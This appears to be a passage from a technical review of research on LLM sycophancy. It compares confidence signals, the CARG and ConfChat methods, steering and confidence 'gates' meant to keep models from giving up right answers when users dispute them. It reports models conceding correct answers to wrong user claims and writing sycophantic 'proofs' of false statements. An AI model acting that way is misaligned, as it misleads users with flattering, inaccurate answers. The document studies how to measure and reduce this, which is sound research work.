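If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the likelihood is the cube root of that, 0.71. Taking the root averages over the tokens, so long answers don't score low just because they are long. The score still measures how predictable the wording is, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true.

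Kumaran and colleagues used a separate call to ask the model how confident it was. They showed it the question, the options and its own answer, and had it choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. Researchers can ask any model to do this, but some models give unusable replies. In *Not One Belief*, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence clustered at zero, and Tran could not extract a number from 96% of Qwen3's truncated replies.

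Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In Tran's version, the model chooses between A for true and B for false, and the score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. This form of self-verification takes very little compute because the model judges its answer in a single token.

A probe works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at every layer. Most probes are logistic regressions, which multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on answers whose correctness they know. Commercial providers rarely expose hidden states, so outside those companies, probes are practical only for open models. Unlike entropy over samples, the five signals don't require repeated answers.

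### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B on 195 trivia questions. Before any objection, likelihood, P(True) and a probe each had an AUROC of about 0.85, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.56. Stated confidence was also far too low, averaging 28% when 59% of the answers were right. A lower threshold could make up for the low average, but not for how poorly stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

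Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence was worse than option probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. But how well option probability worked varied a lot between models. On a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, its AUROC was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Gemma. A probe of Gemma's internal activity just before it answered reached only 0.59, so it found no extra information about which answers were right. A good result on one model may not hold for another, so a designer has to test a signal on the model and the kind of question that the gate will handle.

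### Predicting which answers a model gives up

Lee used option probability to predict which correct answers a model would give up. Alone, it had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80 for three models, each with short and longer replies. Lee then trained a probe on the hidden state just before the first answer and, in four runs, combined it with option probability.

| Model and reply limit | Option probability alone | With the probe | Gain (95% interval) |
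|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | 0.804 | +0.057 (+0.026 to +0.091) |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | 0.841 | +0.044 (+0.018 to +0.072) |
| OLMo-2 7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | 0.806 | +0.052 (+0.027 to +0.076) |
| OLMo-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 0.777 | 0.764 | −0.013 (−0.045 to +0.018) |

The last run had 58 concessions among 295 right answers, probably too few to train a probe with 4,096 inputs. The probe alone did not clearly beat option probability in any run. Lee also found that choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflated the probe's score by about 0.02 in an early analysis. That is nearly half of a typical gain in the table, so small improvements in other probing studies deserve some suspicion.

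Predicting concessions is of limited use to a gate, which can wait for the model's reply and check whether it conceded. The gate has to distinguish mistaken concessions from justified ones, and these AUROCs don't measure that because every answer in the test was right.

Confidence doesn't fully explain which answers the models gave up. OLMo-2 7B gave up 12.8% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%, slightly more than Qwen3-4B's 11.3%. A rule that kept every answer at or above 90% would have saved all of these, but it would also have blocked every correction of a wrong answer held with the same confidence. Lee doesn't report how many such corrections there were.

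### Does a model act on its confidence?

If models already used their confidence to make decisions, a designer might need only a prompt and not a separate gate. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by giving models the chance to abstain, which means declining to answer. The experiment had four phases:

1. Each model answered 1,000 questions with four options, and the researchers recorded its option probability and stated confidence.
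2. The model saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

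GPT-4o's confidence, measured by its option probability in the first phase, was the best predictor of whether it would abstain in the second. A ten-point rise in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely, and at 77% confidence the model was equally likely to abstain or answer. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text.

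GPT-4o's decisions were still poor. The last row of the table gives the calculated result if it had abstained on the same number of questions at random.

| GPT-4o, 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Abstaining at random | about 276 | about 158 | 566 |

Abstaining removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones, which is only a little better than chance. A threshold on GPT-4o's option probability should have done much better, since that probability had an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. The model did use its confidence, but so loosely that it lost most of the information. This is a good reason to have a program apply the threshold.

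In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes a question. The pattern was Gemma's average activity on 25 high-confidence questions minus its average activity on 25 low-confidence ones, all of which it had answered correctly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced this to 7.0%, and subtracting the pattern raised the rate to 66.5%.

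The pattern clearly controls abstention, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it does so through confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent readiness to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, but Gemma always picked its most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as abstaining less.

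Steering also shows that a model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from a third to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A drop this small is roughly what we would expect if Gemma's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

In the fourth phase, the models followed the stated thresholds only roughly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time when the threshold was 100%. Any method that leaves the final comparison to the model could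 have similar trouble, including CARG, which shows the model its confidence scores.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for option probability. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers suggest that a model's decision draws on both the option probabilities and a separate assessment of its own answer. Option probability is still the better guide to whether a model should abstain.

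However, these results are about abstaining rather than conceding, since nobody disputed the models' answers or proposed other ones. A model that declines to answer when unsure might still give way to a user when it is sure. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

### Advice of stated reliability

The city-latitude experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) comes closer to a dispute. A model chose between two options, then read advice of stated accuracy that agreed, disagreed or was blank. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with "xx" so that it could not see what it had chosen.

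They had recorded the option probability of the first answer, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should be after the advice. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in its first answer was above or below that level.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

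Seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although this gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by 30 points too much, moving it on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required. Agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. When the answer was visible, and after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing it, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

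In an ordinary chat, the model can see its first answer and the user disagrees, so the two biases partly cancel and the error is only nine points. Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see that answer, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. A designer who hides the first answer to get a fresh opinion, but leaves the objection in the prompt, would remove the bias that partly offsets the other.

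When its answer was hidden, Gemma behaved as if it had a confidence gate with the threshold set far too high. Advice that is right 50% of the time is worthless when there are two options, so the model should have ignored it, but it switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77%. When the advice was right 60% or 70% of the time, Gemma should have switched only below 60% or 70% confidence, but the actual thresholds were 92% and 96%. As its confidence rose above these thresholds, it quickly became resistant to the advice. Its confidence was therefore a usable signal, and an external gate could apply the right threshold to it.

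Kumaran and colleagues ran three further tests to find out why a visible answer had so much influence:

- They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% for its own right answers, so it was not just copying what it saw.
- They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed fewer answers when it could see them, 17.2% against 33.2%, so the bias doesn't arise simply because text in the prompt outweighs what the model has to recall.
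- They told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The bias disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Gemma seems to favor an answer because it gave that answer. If the model's rating of its first answer decides whether it concedes, the rating prompt could present that answer as someone else's to avoid this bias. Nobody appears to have tested this with a user who disputes the answer.

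The researchers could not analyze every model the same way. They could not measure o1-preview's confidence because its token probabilities were unavailable, and a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters failed to follow the advice at all.

These results also help decide when to read the score. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly where it should be when the prompt showed neither advice nor its own answer, so the errors came from the contents of the prompt, not from asking the question a second time. In the abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues read GPT-4o's option probabilities from the prompt that contained the threshold. Those probabilities already reflected the instruction, so the threshold added almost nothing to predictions of whether GPT-4o would abstain. A score read from the prompt that asks for a decision may reflect little more than that decision.

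### Four signals in the same conversation

Different signals can also move in opposite directions after the same message. Tran measured four signals before and after the user's second message in the 200 trivia conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Tran trained the probe on the first answers and did not retrain it. The first three columns of figures show the average change in each signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two show how well each signal ranked the model's current answers before and after the user disputed the first answer and stated a wrong one.

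| Signal | User asks again | User disputes and states the right answer | User disputes and states a wrong answer | AUROC before wrong answer | AUROC after wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

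When the user only asked again, stated confidence fell while likelihood and the probe's score rose, even though accuracy barely changed. Two gates using different measures could therefore make opposite decisions in the same conversation without good reason. Likelihood probably rose because repeated wording is easy to predict, which would also explain why it became a poor guide after a wrong suggestion. The fall in stated confidence may be specific to this model, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the messages that Tran tested across models.

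A more troubling flaw is that when the user asked again, the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that Qwen kept getting wrong. A gate that treated a rising score as confirmation would keep nearly all of these wrong answers. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model is keeping, not whether that answer is true. On questions that the probe had not seen in training, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models, so it is not a general property of probes. Before a pilot experiment, Tran predicted that the probe would identify right answers after a misleading suggestion better than stated confidence did, but its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

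When the user's wrong suggestion led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The score seems to describe the model's new answer, because it rose by 0.15 when a wrong answer became right. On that reading, the model adopted the user's answer and then gave it, on average, no more than a 16% chance of being true. A gate that treated the fall as lost confidence in the first answer would permit the concessions it should block.

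P(True) might therefore be useful after the reply as well as before it. A gate could let the model answer the challenge, compare P(True) for the old and new answers, and restore the old one if the new one scored lower. Judging by the averages, this would undo many wrongful concessions and leave most corrections in place. Tran didn't test such a rule, and we can't tell from one model's averages how often it would fail. The gate would also take more compute than checking only the first answer, because the model would have to generate the reply first.

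### Confidence in a finished reply

A system could instead have the model write several replies to the user's claim and choose one by its stated confidence, though this barely reduced sycophancy in *BrokenMath*. The test used 504 plausible but false statements adapted from competition problems. The user asks for a proof of each statement, and a reply counts as sycophantic if it "proves" the statement without identifying the flaw.

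Two Qwen3 models wrote and rated the replies, 16 per problem. Choosing the most confident reply did not clearly help either model. The researchers also tried choosing the least confident reply, because a model might be less confident when it has noticed a user's mistake. This reduced sycophantic replies by 6.4 points from 65.1% for the larger model, but brought no useful gain for the smaller one. Scores computed from the models' internals were also ineffective.

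Checking the work was more effective than rating it. When the smaller model repeatedly verified and revised its solution, its rate of sycophantic replies fell from 55.6% to 43.1%. The models in *BrokenMath* had no earlier answer to defend, so the test isn't evidence against a gate that measures confidence before the objection. It is a reason not to ask a model how sure it is of a proof it has already based on the user's false premise.

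### Adjusting the score for the user's message

Sometimes a gate has to measure confidence after the user has spoken, for instance because the message contains evidence. The designer may then try to correct the score, for example with MTCal, a calibrator trained for multi-turn conversations. According to Tran, its developers built it after finding that likelihood can rise when persuasion moves a model to a wrong answer. Only rescaling likelihood would not be enough for a gate, because the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC after a wrong suggestion in Tran's test would still be 0.63.

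Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, corrected the model's confidence score according to the kind of message the user sent. They put the user's suggestion in the same prompt as the question, so the model had no first answer to give up. They used two sets of hard reasoning and knowledge questions and a forecasting task, in which the model reads part of a conversation and predicts, for example, whether a negotiation will end in a deal.

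Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points on the questions and by 21 to 45 points on the forecasts, depending on the model. Only 1.5% of the examined explanations mentioned the user's suggestion, so a gate could rarely detect the suggestion's influence from the reply.

Despite this, confidence estimates tended to become more accurate when users made suggestions. Sicilia and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They take this as evidence that confidence can help users spot sycophantic answers.

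The improvement may mean less than that, because they refitted the estimates for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. Suppose wrong suggestions cut a model's accuracy from 60% to 20%. Estimating 60% for every answer before the suggestions would give a Brier score of 0.24, and estimating 20% for every answer afterwards would give 0.16. The score would improve by a third, although neither set of estimates would help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the question sets, the ordinary method explained only 2.0 to 6.5% of the variation in correctness beyond what average accuracy already predicted.

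That method is Platt scaling, which fits two constants, α and β, to convert a raw confidence score *Z* into a probability *P*. The researchers' own method, SyRoUP, adds a pair of constants for each kind of message *u*:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = (α + α*ᵤ*)*Z* + β + β*ᵤ*

The user's message can contain no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, a suggestion the user is "about 20% sure" of, or one the user is "about 80% sure" of. The same raw score can therefore lead to different probabilities depending on what the user wrote.

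SyRoUP explained 4.9 to 13.1% of the variation on the question sets. Its advantage was 11 points when the users' suggestions were always right, but only 0.1 points when a quarter of them were right. In the first case, the presence of a suggestion is itself strong evidence that the model's answer will be correct, and the extra constants capture this.

On the forecasts, SyRoUP's benefit depended on whether users' stated confidence matched their accuracy. When users who claimed to be 80% sure were right 80% of the time, and those who claimed to be 20% sure were right 20% of the time, SyRoUP raised the share of variation explained by token probability from about zero to 5.0%. The share stayed near zero when users were right half the time whatever they claimed. A gate could use the same method to set a different threshold for each kind of message, but the thresholds would be wrong if its users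 were more or less reliable than those in the training data.

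## Showing the model its own confidence scores

Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG) writes a measured confidence score next to each answer in the conversation, where the model can read it when the user objects. The methods described so far mostly leave the score with a program or ask the model to judge itself. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARG and reported that it made GPT-4o steadier under repeated challenges, but Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that it failed on reasoning models. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the papers suggest.

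### How CARG works

CARG repeats three steps in every round:

1. The system prompt makes the model state its choice in a fixed form, "The correct answer: X". CARG reads the probability that the model gave to each token of this statement and combines them into one score.
2. CARG stores the score with the answer in the conversation history.
3. When the user objects, the model reads the history, including the scores, and writes its next reply.

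The score is the length-normalized likelihood of the answer statement:

confidence = exp((1/|*S*|) Σ log *p*(*w*))

Here *S* contains the tokens "The", "correct", "answer", ":" and X, and *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* given the text before it. The score is the fifth root of the product of the five tokens' probabilities.

Only X depends on the question. The system prompt dictates the other four tokens, so the model should produce them with near certainty, and including them raises every score. If their probabilities are all 1 and the model gives X a probability of 50%, the score is the fifth root of 0.5, or 87%. Even at 25%, which is no better than a guess among four options, the score is 76%. A model given the 87% score in its history has no way to recover the 50% probability it gave X.

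*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample history in the CARG style, with scores from the paper's own calibrator. A user asks who the first monarch of the House of Lancaster was, and the history stores the model's answer as "Henry IV [confidence: 0.65]". The user objects, the model repeats its answer, and the score rises to 0.69. After an insult, the model repeats the answer again, with a score of 0.75. In the last stored answer, the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, who was never king, with a score of 0.44.

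CARG is a soft gate, with no threshold and nothing that blocks a concession. Li and colleagues express the third step as choosing the most probable reply given the history and its scores, so the method depends on the model treating a high score as a reason to keep its answer and a low one as a reason to reconsider. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o followed even explicit confidence thresholds only roughly.

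### The result for GPT-4o

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same test that they later used on reasoning models. The model answered 700 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and they followed each correct answer with eight different challenges.

| Challenge | Right answers without CARG | Right answers with CARG |
|---|---|---|
| First | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Fourth | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Eighth | 71.9% | 74.1% |
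| Average of all eight | 71.3% | 74.8% |

CARG's average gain was 3.5 points, but most of it came later in the conversation. After the first challenge, CARG was ahead by only 0.7 points, or five questions out of 700, so this experiment shows almost no benefit for a user who objects once and then accepts the reply.

The percentages look low because they count all 700 questions, including those that GPT-4o got wrong at the start. The 2026 paper gives 91.3% for the same GPT-4o baseline, which agrees with the 71.34% average here. GPT-4o initially got 547 questions right (78.14%), and 71.34% of 700 is 499.4, which is 91.3% of 547. *CARG*, the web page about the method by Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), describes the 71.3% and 74.8% as conditional on a right first answer, but this must be a mistake.

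The published results begin with the first challenge, so they don't show how many first answers were right in the CARG run. If that run also began with 547 right answers, it kept 95.7% of them on average, and the share missing in a typical round fell by half, from 8.7% to 4.3%. A few extra right answers at the start would account for part of the gain.

Always keeping the first answer would have scored 78.1%, 3.3 points better than CARG, without using confidence scores. This result was almost inevitable because Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly on those questions. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that CARG improves stability "without sacrificing accuracy", but GPT-4o had no chance to correct a wrong first answer, so the experiment couldn't detect the most likely loss of accuracy.

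We also can't tell whether the scores themselves made the difference. Small changes to the system prompt had larger effects on GPT-4o than CARG did. When the prompt described the user as friendly and perhaps unable to follow some of the content, average accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.5%. Adding any number to each answer might also change how the model responds. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper can't rule this out because it doesn't test GPT-4o with meaningless scores.

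The case for CARG rested partly on the claim that GPT-4o's average confidence and accuracy were "highly synchronized" from round to round. The published averages for its default setting have a correlation of only about 0.36 over the eight rounds, even after correcting a confidence of 79.9% that looks like a misprint for 98.6%. Even a strong correlation between round averages wouldn't show that confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones on individual questions, which is what a gate needs it to do.

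Li and colleagues report that CARG's advantage was significant at p < 0.001 in a paired t-test. A test on the eight pairs of round averages gives a result in that range, but it treats the rounds as independent even though they come from the same questions and conversations. The grading may also contain errors. The paper presents GPT-4o's answer of 4 to a question about the order of a factor group as an example of a wrong first answer, but 4 is correct.

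### The test on GPT-5.1

In 2026, Li and colleagues applied CARG to reasoning models. All the numerical results with CARG are for GPT-5.1. They tested confidence scores computed from the whole reply, scores computed from the answer statement alone, and random scores. The table shows average accuracy over eight challenges to answers that were initially correct, along with the position-weighted consistency score. This score gives each round 45% of the weight of the one before, so staying right in the early rounds raises it most.

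| Scores in the history | Average accuracy | Position-weighted consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50% | 1.765 |
| From the whole reply | 98.39% | 1.773 |
| From the answer statement | 98.29% | 1.769 |
| Random | 98.88% | 1.778 |
| None, as reported in the main results | 98.92% | 1.780 |

The paper concludes that CARG fails for reasoning models and that random scores work better than real ones. But whether CARG helped or hurt depends on the metric. Both kinds of real score did slightly worse than no score on average accuracy and slightly better on position-weighted consistency.

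The choice of baseline matters just as much. The paper gives two results for GPT-5.1 without CARG, 98.50% and 98.92%, and doesn't explain the difference. This 0.42-point difference is twice the gap between the lower baseline and CARG with answer scores, and larger than the apparent benefit of random scores over that baseline. Compared with the higher baseline, random scores didn't improve either metric.

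The gaps amount to at most a few answers per round. The CARG run with answer scores had 579 right first answers, of which an average of about ten were wrong in each round. With random scores, the figure would be between six and seven. This difference would be significant by a conventional test if all the replies were independent, but each question contributes eight replies from one conversation, so a few unstable questions could produce it. The gap between CARG with answer scores and the lower baseline is about one answer per round, which could easily be due to chance even if the replies were independent.

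The paper refers to Appendix D for breakdowns by model and statistical comparisons, but the appendix has no significance tests of CARG. It gives accuracy in each round for one CARG run and for nine models without CARG. Only two reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS, match or exceed CARG's average accuracy without any intervention, though the appendix says most do. Comparing CARG on one model with different models that lack it is also weak evidence about the method.

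GPT-5.1 was also a poor choice for detecting a benefit from CARG, because it could gain at most 1.5 points over the lower baseline, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 86.3% and 89.9% under the same challenges, so either would have left much more room for improvement, provided that the researchers could obtain its token probabilities.

### Explaining the failure

Li and colleagues blame overconfidence. The model's confidence scores averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 75 to 100%. Their correlation with correctness was 0.07 (not statistically significant), and their AUROC was 0.57. They suggest that writing a long justification makes a reasoning model highly confident, whether or not its answer is right.

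Non-reasoning models can also have high averages. In the 2025 experiment, where CARG appeared to help, GPT-4o's average scores were mostly between 97 and 99%, higher than the reasoning model's. The formula alone could also produce the clustering. If the four fixed tokens have probabilities of 1, a score of 93.5% means that the model gave X a probability of about 71%, and scores of 75 to 100% correspond to probabilities of 24 to 100%. These probabilities would be ordinary for a four-option question. The scores would be easier to tell apart if the history included the probability of X instead of the average over the whole statement.

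That change wouldn't fix the low AUROC, since taking a fifth root doesn't change how the answers rank. But the AUROC may not measure what a gate needs. The paper's analysis of flips by confidence covers 579 answers, all initially correct. If the AUROC comes from the same set, it shows only how well confidence predicted which correct answers the model would keep when challenged, as do the AUROCs that Lee measured for concessions.

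The flip analysis divides the 579 answers into three equal groups by confidence:

| Confidence | Flip rate | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 9.3% | 18 of 193 |
| Middle third | 6.7% | 13 of 193 |
| Highest third | 6.2% | 12 of 193 |

Li and colleagues infer that CARG mainly protects the answers that need it least, rather than the vulnerable ones. The pattern is plausible because it matches what Lee found, but the highest and lowest groups differ by only six answers, which could easily be chance. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the first one. CARG has no threshold, so it can favor high-confidence answers only if the model responds to differences between scores, and those differences are mostly small if nearly all the scores are around 93%.

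Their third explanation is that any score in the history helps, and that random scores help most because they spread this benefit evenly. They compare the effect to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The analogy is weak because CARG doesn't train the model and only changes the text it reads.

The random scores are still a valuable control, and a clearer version would be easy to run. One condition could attach the same score, say 95%, to every answer. Another could swap the scores of high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If all the versions worked equally well, the model would be reacting to the presence of a score rather than its value. The paper gives the range of the random scores as 50 to 100% in one place and 0 to 100% in another. The difference matters because the first range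 includes no scores that suggest an answer is probably wrong.

Two versions of one likelihood score brought no clear benefit to GPT-5.1, which rarely gave up a right answer. This result from one model doesn't establish that random scores are better than real ones, or that reasoning makes confidence useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test self-consistency, confidence from a separate verifier, or calibrated abstention.

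### Scores that mislead later replies

CARG adds a new score after every reply, and the user's messages can distort those later scores.

Zhang and colleagues measured this on short-answer questions, using the same kind of likelihood score. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6.4 percentage points for first answers to 26.4 points after one persuasive message, and the model became overconfident. Averaged over three datasets, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

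Suppose CARG records 80% for a right answer and then 90% for the wrong answer that replaces it. A model that used the scores as intended would defend the wrong answer. Repetition can also raise an answer's likelihood, as in *Not One Belief*, so the model might keep a wrong answer because its score has risen. Storing only the score from before the first challenge would prevent both problems.

### A later test and two redesigns

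Zhang and colleagues also tested CARG itself on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. CARG kept accuracy higher over several rounds of persuasion than a system prompt that warned the model about malicious users and told it to check its own knowledge. This result provides some independent support for CARG on small models that don't reason at length. However, they didn't compare CARG with a version that used random scores, so the result doesn't show whether the actual confidence values mattered.

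Their own method, ConfChat, did better than CARG. It applies confidence while the model is choosing each token, so the model doesn't have to interpret a number in its history. The confidence comes from a probe. For each of the five most probable next tokens, ConfChat calculates:

score = 0.4 × token probability + 0.6 × estimated confidence

After a challenge, it makes two lists of scored tokens, one with only the original question in the prompt and one with the challenge included. It adds the two scores of any token that appears on both lists, then chooses the token with the highest total.

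For example, suppose the first token of "Henry IV" scores 0.8 without the challenge and 0.4 with it, for a total of 1.2. A token that appears only after the challenge has a single score, which should be at most 1, so it can't win. This protects a right answer well, but it protects a wrong answer just as well if the right one wasn't among the model's original candidates. Even a user with excellent evidence could fail to change the answer. The experiments would seldom reveal this problem, because none of the challenges was designed to supply the right answer or evidence for it. ConfChat also has to evaluate five candidates for every token.

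Another option is to keep CARG's format but improve the number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model to state its confidence more accurately. The training penalty is a version of the Brier score, averaged over all the confidence levels the model might state:

penalty = Σ *q*ᵢ(*y* − *i*/100)²

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model outputs a confidence of *i*%, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The expected penalty is lowest when the model outputs the percentage closest to its real chance of being right.

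ConfTuner training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy across five datasets from 27.7 to 10.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 37.8 to 28.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. ConfTuner improves the scores but doesn't decide whether the model concedes. For that, a designer could write the scores into the conversation history or, more simply, have a program compare them with a threshold. No published experiment appears to have tested either method with a user who disputes the answer.

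## Fewer wrongful concessions or a more stubborn model

Li and colleagues challenged only right answers when they tested CARG, so their results can't show whether it made the model more stubborn. Any method that reduces wrongful concessions raises the same doubt. The model may have become better at telling good challenges from bad ones, or it may give in less often to both.

### The selectivity test

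A fair test includes challenges to both right and wrong first answers and compares the results with and without the method. Let *k*₀ be the rate of wrongful concessions and *c*₀ the rate of corrections without the method, and let *k*₁ and *c*₁ be the same rates with it.

share of wrongful concessions prevented = (*k*₀ − *k*₁)/*k*₀

share of corrections prevented = (*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*c*₀

The method is selective only if it prevents a larger share of wrongful concessions than of corrections. A program that tossed a coin whenever the model tried to change its answer, and restored the old answer on heads, would not be selective, because it would prevent half of the wrongful concessions and half of the corrections.

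A selective method can lower accuracy, as the stricter of the two hypothetical gates described earlier did for Qwen3-4B. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a method is selective, because even the coin toss raises accuracy when a model makes more wrongful concessions than corrections.

### Steering every answer

Lee applied steering, the method that changed how often Gemma abstained, to disputed answers. Lee averaged the model's activity just after the challenge on right answers that it went on to keep, and subtracted the average on right answers that it went on to give up. Adding the resulting "keep" pattern to Qwen3-4B at one layer cut wrongful concessions from 6.1% to zero, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

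The steering prevented all the wrongful concessions but also 89% of the corrections, so it barely passes the selectivity test, and Lee reports that accuracy didn't change. If the model started with about 66% of its answers right, as in Lee's other MMLU runs, the steering saved about 40 right answers and prevented about 42 corrections per 1,000 questions.

Lee then tried to make the pattern more selective by removing the part it shared with a similar pattern for wrong answers, but this produced the same trade-off. Random patterns of equal size had no systematic effect on Qwen3-4B, so the keep pattern's effect there was not just from disrupting the model. In Qwen3-8B, the keep pattern was weak, reducing wrongful concessions from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and random patterns raised or lowered wrongful concessions and corrections together. In OLMo-2 7B, the keep pattern did no better than a random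 pattern. Lee's system prompt against unexplained changes, described earlier, had no measurable effect.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) measured how often a model agreed with users who were wrong and with users who were right. The model agreed with wrong claims 93% of the time when the prompt was casual and 5% of the time when it was neutral. A steering pattern that Buchan derived from the casual prompts reduced agreement with right claims about hard facts by 3% on casual prompts and by 30% on neutral ones. The steering did more damage on neutral prompts, where there was little sycophancy to remove, which is a good argument for an intervention that switches on only when needed.

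### Steering with a gate

Lee's next experiment is the closest published test of a confidence gate on disputed answers. Lee applied the keep pattern only when a gate estimated that the first answer was right. Some versions also applied the opposite pattern to the other answers, to make the model more likely to change them. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points.

| | Best working gate | Oracle gate |
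|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The gates helped little in either model, but for different reasons. In Qwen3-8B, the best gate achieved two-thirds of the oracle's gain, so the main limit was the steering, which hardly affected this model even when applied to exactly the right answers. In Qwen3-4B, the steering worked, but the best gate achieved only 6% of the oracle's gain.

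To see why the gates' AUROC of up to 0.81 wasn't enough, suppose that 660 of 1,000 first answers are right and that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.81, a threshold halfway between the curves puts about 27% of each group on the wrong side. The gate then treats 425 answers as wrong, though 176 of them are right.

Pushing the model to change those 425 answers would probably lower its accuracy. If it switched all of them to another option at random, it would lose 176 right answers and correct about 83 wrong ones, because only one of the three remaining options is right. An oracle avoids this risk because it knows which answers are wrong. Lee's oracle probably gained a lot from pushing the model to change wrong answers, since it added 6.9 points and blocking every wrongful concession would have added only four or five.

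A working gate can avoid the risk by protecting answers without ever pushing the model to change them, but it will still fail to protect many of the low-confidence correct answers that the model is likely to give up. Lee also reports the best result among several gates and thresholds, so even the 0.4-point gain may be an overestimate.

The experiment doesn't rule out better gates. Lee used small models compressed to 4-bit form, multiple-choice questions and a single challenge, and the Qwen models had to answer the challenge without reasoning. The gate also controlled the steering, not the answer itself. A program that restored the first answer would protect every answer the gate selected, but Lee didn't test one.

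### Useful updating falls too

Shapira and colleagues argue that steering and similar methods make models less responsive to corrections because models treat a user's claim like any other new information in the prompt. They gave four frontier models MMLU-Pro questions along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply made little difference, so a tendency to please a user who is watching doesn't explain much of the effect.

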